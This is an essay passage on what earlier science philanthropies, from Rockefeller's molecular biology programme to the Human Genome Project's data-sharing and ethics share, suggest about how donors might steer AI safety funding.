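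He also argues that philanthropy is well placed to support causes with a strong ethical case but no majority behind them. That is a good reason to fund research that voters would overlook, but a weaker one to fund a campaign for a law that binds everyone. The safety donors also face rich opponents. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a new political group that had more than $100 million and opposed strict AI regulation.

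Donors could answer part of the criticism by publishing every policy grant along with the AI shares they held when they made it. Officials could then check whether the expert advising them is funded by a donor who would profit from the advice.

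## What do earlier science philanthropies show about steering a field?

Foundations have changed the direction of young scientific fields with modest sums, mostly where governments and companies were spending little. AI safety still resembles those fields, but AI capabilities research does not, because companies spend far more on it than philanthropy could. Earlier cases also show that funding for peaceful research can end up contributing to weapons, that open data noticeably speeds up later work, and that redirecting established scientists is expensive.

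### Rockefeller and molecular biology

Warren Weaver, a mathematician, joined the Rockefeller Foundation in 1932 to run its natural sciences division. He believed the tools of physics and chemistry could answer questions about living things, and he led a programme on that basis from 1933 to 1951. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, his staff looked for researchers whose work already crossed disciplines and persuaded them to tackle biological problems. Grantees included Linus Pauling, who studied chemical bonds, and George Beadle and Edward Tatum, who studied how genes control metabolism. Weaver named the field "molecular biology" in 1938.

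When Warren Weaver directed the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences program, he had hardly any competition from other funders. In *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), the historian Lily Kay estimates that the foundation spent about $25 million on molecular biology in the United States between 1932 and 1959, an average of about $900,000 a year. In 1938, Congress gave $464,000 to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), now the largest public funder of American medical research.

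How much Weaver achieved is disputed. The Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, credits the Rockefeller Foundation with establishing molecular biology "almost singlehandedly". Admirers often cite a count that 15 of the 18 scientists who won Nobel Prizes for molecular biology between 1954 and 1965 had received Rockefeller money. This is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because a foundation that funded many of the best laboratories would have backed many future winners even if it had changed nothing. The historian Kohler judges that Weaver's policies deeply influenced several disciplines, especially biochemistry.

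Another historian, Pnina Abir-Am, accepts that the Rockefeller Foundation sped up the study of life at the level of molecules but denies that it directly helped create molecular biology. In *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*, García Deister (2011) extends Abir-Am's criticism to the operon model, François Jacob and Jacques Monod's account of how bacteria switch genes on and off.

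The disagreement is partly about whether molecular biology means the study of large biological molecules with physical instruments or the theory of how genes store and use information. Weaver's programme was central to the first, but its links to the second are looser. Monod visited the California Institute of Technology on a Rockefeller fellowship in 1936, about 25 years before the operon model. The fellowship may have been worthwhile, but it hardly shows that the foundation steered him towards the discovery.

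*A Report on Scientific Branch-Creation*, an essay on the programme, argues that Weaver was not just lucky, because he later moved money into agricultural research that led to high-yielding rice. Two successes are better evidence than one, but people write about Weaver because he succeeded, and nobody has compared him with a fair sample of foundation officers who made similar bets.

The foundation's influence is easier to see in its later work on rice genetics. When the trustees approved the programme in 1984, no DNA map of rice existed. Grantees had made one by 1988, and by 1990 they had genetically altered the plant for the first time. More than 700 scientists from about 30 countries had taken part by the time the programme ended in 2000. However, the archive's account overstates the benefits. It credits golden rice, a variety with added vitamin A, with offering better nutrition to millions,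 but farmers in the Philippines had barely begun to grow it when a court stopped them in 2024.

Like biology in 1933, AI safety in the 2010s had few funders and few people. Coefficient Giving's large share of safety funding gives it some of the influence that Weaver had, including the ability to favour the methods it finds most promising. By contrast, if the thirteen funders in Manifund's table put everything they expect to give in 2026 into general-purpose open models, they would add less than 1% to the illustrative estimate of world spending on capabilities. A funder of narrow biological datasets is closer to Weaver's position, because few others pay for the same measurements.

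Weaver also planned for the foundation to stop funding molecular biology once government and industry began to fund it on a larger scale. An AI funder could likewise plan to stop funding a safety method once developers have started to pay for it.

### The Berkeley magnet

The Rockefeller Foundation also paid for cyclotrons, which accelerate charged particles in a widening spiral. The Rockefeller Archive Center records $80,000 in 1938 and 1939 for a 60-inch cyclotron under Ernest Lawrence at the University of California, then $1,150,000 in 1940 for a 184-inch one. *Forging a National Laboratory System in a Time of Peril*, Preuss's history from the laboratory Lawrence founded, gives $1.4 million for the larger machine, perhaps because that figure includes other donors. Lawrence wanted the machine for research on the atomic nucleus.

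The magnet turned out to be useful for making a bomb. Natural uranium consists almost entirely of uranium-238, and the lighter uranium-235 that a bomb needs is chemically almost identical. But if both kinds of atom carry the same charge and pass through the same voltage, a magnet bends them into circles of slightly different sizes:

radius ∝ √mass, and √(238/235) ≈ 1.0064

The heavier atoms follow a circle about 0.64% wider. If the radius is four feet, the two streams land about 0.6 inches apart after half a turn, so separate containers can catch them.

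Lawrence asked for another $60,000 to finish the magnet sooner. Weaver guessed why and told him not to explain, so that neither would be sharing a secret. Weaver told the foundation's president, Raymond Fosdick, what he had guessed, and the trustees approved the grant without being told the reason. Lawrence's team completed the magnet in May 1942 and used it to show how to separate uranium-235 in larger quantities. The government then built a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Berkeley chemists also used the smaller cyclotron to make the first plutonium, the material in the Nagasaki bomb.

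The 1940 grant therefore shows how money for peaceful research can contribute to a weapon without anyone acting in bad faith. The extra $60,000 is not an example of this, because Weaver and Fosdick suspected what it was for. Nobody had described the danger to the trustees, so they could not weigh it.

Lawrence later told Fosdick that there would have been no atomic bomb without the foundation. He was thanking a donor and may have exaggerated, since the government could have paid for a magnet itself once it took the project seriously. But the government was slow to take it seriously. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that private foundations were the main funders of American university work on isotope separation and chain reactions in 1939 and 1940.

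This case shows a weakness in estimating a grant's effect from average spending. The two grants for the large cyclotron totaled $1.21 million, about 0.06% of the Manhattan Project's roughly $2 billion cost. By that method, they saved a three-year project about 16 hours. But replacing the cyclotron's 4,200-ton magnet would have taken many months, and the Hiroshima bomb fell only nine days before Japan announced its surrender. A small grant for something scarce can matter far more than its share of total spending suggests, especially before larger funders arrive.

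Fosdick wrote that his conscience was "deeply troubled". Weaver thought that if the United States had not built the bomb first, another country would have. Safety donors have made a similar argument for backing OpenAI and Anthropic. In 1945 the foundation gave $25,000 for a conference on the bomb's social implications, about 2% of what it had spent on the large cyclotron.

The closest AI equivalent to Lawrence's magnet is shared computing power, since a funder cannot be sure how a government or a new owner will use it in an emergency. But the magnet was exceptional for its time, while frontier developers already have more computing power than any foundation could buy. The risk of repeating this history is greater with inputs that companies lack, such as new measurements of what makes a virus more harmful.

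### Open genes and open mice

The public Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, had unusually strict rules on sharing data. In 1996 the heads of its largest laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to post new DNA sequences online within 24 hours, replacing an American policy that had allowed six months. Laboratories could expect withholding data to count against them in future grant reviews.

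The company Celera began sequencing the human genome in 1999 and disclosed a draft in 2001. Academics could use its data for free in non-commercial research, but nobody could redistribute it, and companies had to negotiate a licence for commercial discoveries. By 2003 the public project had resequenced all of Celera's genes, which ended the restrictions.

Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, used this accident of timing to measure how much the restrictions reduced later research and diagnostic testing. Celera had been first to sequence 1,682 of the 27,882 genes in her data. By 2009, researchers had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of these genes, compared with 2.1 on other genes sequenced in 2001. About 3% of Celera's genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

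The public laboratories had deliberately started with medically important genes, so Celera's may have been less promising anyway. Williams dealt with this in three ways:

1. She compared genes that had attracted similar numbers of papers before anyone sequenced them. Celera's genes still had about 20% to 30% less follow-on research and product development.
2. She followed the same genes over time. Publications rose in the first year after a gene became public and stayed higher.
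3. She compared 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with 635 that became public in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which group a gene fell into, so the extra year was close to random. Knowledge of the later group's links to disease and other traits stayed about a year behind.

The third comparison is the most convincing, because both groups started under the same restrictions. It suggests that even a short delay in opening data can do lasting harm.

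Her study does not test whether 24 hours is better than six months. It also leaves out a benefit of Celera's entry, which prompted the public project to move its target date up from 2005 to 2003. Some scientists may have worked on other genes, so total research may have fallen by less than 20% to 30%. Other restrictions may do less harm. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Bhaven Sampat and Williams found that patents on human genes had no important effect on later research or products.

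Research on engineered mice is consistent with the Celera study. The chemical company DuPont controlled the Cre-lox technique, which lets scientists switch on a gene in particular cells (Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues). In the late 1990s, NIH reached agreements that made such mice easier for academics to use. In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) compared research before and after the agreements, and accounted for general trends by also tracking research on mice the agreements did not cover. Openness brought in new researchers and led to a wider range of projects. Williams cites an earlier version of the study, in which citations to papers on the affected mice rose by 20% to 40% relative to citations to papers on the other mice.

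These results are consistent. If restrictions reduce follow-on work by 20% to 30%, removing them increases it by 25% to 43%. This increase is a reasonable first guess for the effect of opening a scientific dataset that people could already get on worse terms. A dataset that would not exist without the grant could have a much larger effect.

Neither study separates protective from dangerous research, so the figures alone cannot show how openness affects the balance. If a dataset's users did nine times as much capability work as safety work, and opening it increased both by the same percentage, the break-even factor would be about 11, the same as for any grant split in that ratio.

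Openness probably helps smaller users more than frontier developers, which can pay for access much as large drug companies did when they reportedly paid Celera $5 million to $15 million a year for its data. Murray and colleagues count a wider range of uses as a benefit, but with some biological data it is a danger, because a funder cannot foresee who will use the data or for what.

### A fixed share for ethics

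The Human Genome Project also reserved part of its budget for research on its own consequences. James Watson, its first director at NIH, announced the idea in 1988. The programme studied ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI), such as whether employers or insurers might discriminate against people because of their genes. The programme's share of the NIH genome budget rose from 3% to 5% in 1991 (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022, *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*). Congress made 5% the legal minimum in 1993.

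The rule did guarantee money. By the end of the 1999 financial year, NIH's genome institute had spent more than $58 million on the programme, and its partner in the project, the Department of Energy, had spent another $18.2 million. The share continued after the project ended. NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) puts it at $23.53 million for 2023, when the institute's budget for outside research must have been about $470 million. Dutch and Norwegian programmes later reserved similar shares.

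The programme's funding gave it little authority. Its working group was meant to guide research and develop policy options. In 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed the group's plan for a book on behavioural genetics, and its chair, Lori Andrews, resigned in protest. Collins replied that the group needed some limits because it was not a free-standing commission. The sociologist Troy Duster, who replaced Andrews for a time, wanted the group to be independent and asked why the split should not be 50:50. The remaining members resigned after an outside review, and by 1997 the group had lost its advisory role.

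The ELSI programme's effect on policy is hard to measure. In 2008 Congress banned genetic discrimination in health insurance and employment, both concerns of the programme from the start, though the ban does not cover life insurance. ELSI scholars helped define the problem and supplied evidence, but patients' groups and sympathetic politicians also campaigned for years, and there is no similar genome project without such a programme to compare it with. Dolan and colleagues, who work in the field, credit the programme with thousands of publications, but that does not show that the research changed decisions.

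AI funders could easily copy the idea of a fixed share. Five per cent of the $152 million behind the OLMo models is $7.6 million, which would pay for more than 120 training runs of the size that Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat. Coefficient's 20% offset in metascience is a voluntary version of the same idea.

Such a rule would matter much more if it applied to companies. Five per cent of the illustrative $200 billion is $10 billion, five times the assumed world total for safety. Only a law or an agreement among developers could impose this minimum, and developers would have reason to call ordinary product work "safety". Some might barely have to change. Anthropic disclosed using 6% of its research computing power for safety in one week, which would already meet a 5% minimum.

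ELSI researchers mostly studied consequences and proposed rules, so the programme is a better guide to AI policy research than to technical safeguards. Its history suggests that researchers who may have to criticise a project should not depend on that project's director for permission to publish. An AI funder could apply this by paying an outside evaluator directly instead of telling the grantee to set aside 5% for evaluation.

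### The cost of changing direction

Weaver persuaded physicists and chemists to study living things, but redirecting scientists is usually expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied special NIH calls that reserve money for research on a chosen topic. He used a text-matching program to measure how similar each call was to a scientist's earlier papers, then estimated how much extra money would make up for a less familiar topic, accounting for how many competitors the scientist would expect.

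Shifting a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation, a fairly small change, required a fourfold increase in funding. That increase was $1 million a year according to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

Myers's online appendix illustrates how small the change is, using the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. The possible next projects it lists are at different distances from that work, but all would look like virology to an outsider: they include a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, and a method for tracking genetic changes in viruses.

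Special calls mostly attract people who already work on similar topics. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists whose work was most similar to a call affected the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile of similarity. A funder may conclude that its call created a field when it mainly paid people who were about to do similar work. Citing the working paper, ACSH, an American science advocacy group, reports that many grantees returned to their main interests when the money ended.

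Targeted calls can still be worthwhile. Myers also found that they seemed to attract more productive scientists, and this benefit may outweigh the extra cost.

Scientists who change direction often produce less influential work at first. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, examined millions of papers and patents and found that the further researchers move from their previous work, the less impact the new work tends to have. The penalty appears across fields and career stages. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that doctoral applicants from another discipline were less likely to be admitted and, if they enrolled, less likely to graduate. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field may remove about three-quarters of the admissions penalty, but the evidence is only suggestive.

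A training fellowship such as MATS may work partly in that way, because its mentors can vouch for newcomers. It is also cheaper. The extra $1 million a year from Myers's working paper would cover the stipends and computing budgets of 37 MATS fellows, excluding housing, travel and mentors' time. Funders who want more safety researchers should therefore probably put more effort into people early in their careers than into persuading established professors to switch.

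Moving an AI company's researchers into safety could cost more or less than Myers's figure. The change of topic may be small, since a specialist in reinforcement learning can use the same skills in either kind of work. But these researchers may have to give up a technology company's salary, shares and computing power, which an NIH-funded virologist changing topics usually does not. The same benefits make it easy for a grant-funded safety researcher to move the other way.

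Giving scientists more freedom is another way to change what they study. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large research charity, with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on NIH grants. The institute appointed investigators for five years, usually renewed them at least once and let them change their plans. NIH grants typically lasted three to five years, paid for specific projects and were hard to renew after a failure.

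Howard Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, which suggests that they took more risks instead of simply being better scientists. Their topics became more novel after the appointment. But the appointments were not random, and they brought money and prestige as well as freedom, so freedom may explain only part of the difference.

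Coefficient's grant to Resolution resembles the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's approach in guaranteeing a large sum and supporting several lines of research at once. This freedom suits alignment theory, where nobody knows which idea will work. But a safety funder cares a great deal if a promising result leads a grantee towards capabilities, whereas Howard Hughes was content for its investigators to explore any part of biology.

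### Crowding out and crowding in

Whether a grant displaces other money depends on who would otherwise pay. Most good estimates concern government funding, and they differ widely.

Federal funding for university research often attracts money from other sources. Payne (2001), in *Measuring the Effect of Federal Research Funding on Private Donations at Research Universities*, estimated that each extra federal dollar brought in about 65 cents in donations. Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman (2016), in *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding*, found that a 1% rise in federal money was associated with a rise of about 0.4% in research funding from nonprofits and nearly 0.5% from industry. A federal grant may help pay for staff and equipment that make a laboratory more attractive to other funders, and it shows them that expert reviewers approved of the work.

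Charities in general show the opposite pattern. In *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (2011), Andreoni and Payne studied more than 8,000 charities and found that each dollar of government grants reduced other donations by about 75 cents. Nearly all of the drop occurred because charities put less effort into fundraising, not because donors decided they were no longer needed. A safety funder could reduce this effect by asking grantees to keep fundraising.

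The evidence on whether public research funding leads companies to spend more of their own money is mixed but leans towards yes. In *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, David, Hall and Toole (2000) found that about a third of the earlier studies they reviewed reported that public funding displaced private spending. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, by Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, used changes in defence budgets to isolate the effect of public funding. When governments paid for 10% more research in an industry, companies raised their own research spending by about 5%. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, compared small energy companies that narrowly won an American government grant with those that narrowly missed one. An early grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later attracting venture capital.

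Most science funders count it as a success when their grants attract private money, but for an AI funder that depends on what the money pays for. Investors backed Theorem, a code-verification start-up, after philanthropic funders did, and its work makes AI both safer and easier to sell. A grant for an open model could also attract investment, but most of it would probably go into capabilities.

The grant in the worked example added $35 million each to safety and capabilities. If the safety half displaces other funding at the 75% rate found among charities, while the capabilities half attracts another 65 cents per dollar, as at research universities, safety gains $8.75 million and capabilities gain $57.75 million. The break-even factor then falls from 100 to about 15. This combination is deliberately pessimistic, and the reverse could happen if other donors followed a respected safety grant.

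None of these studies examined whether a frontier developer cuts its safety budget when a charity starts funding similar work. They also did not cover a market where private spending exceeds grants by as much as it does in AI, although a developer's budget for one kind of safety test may be no larger than a grant.
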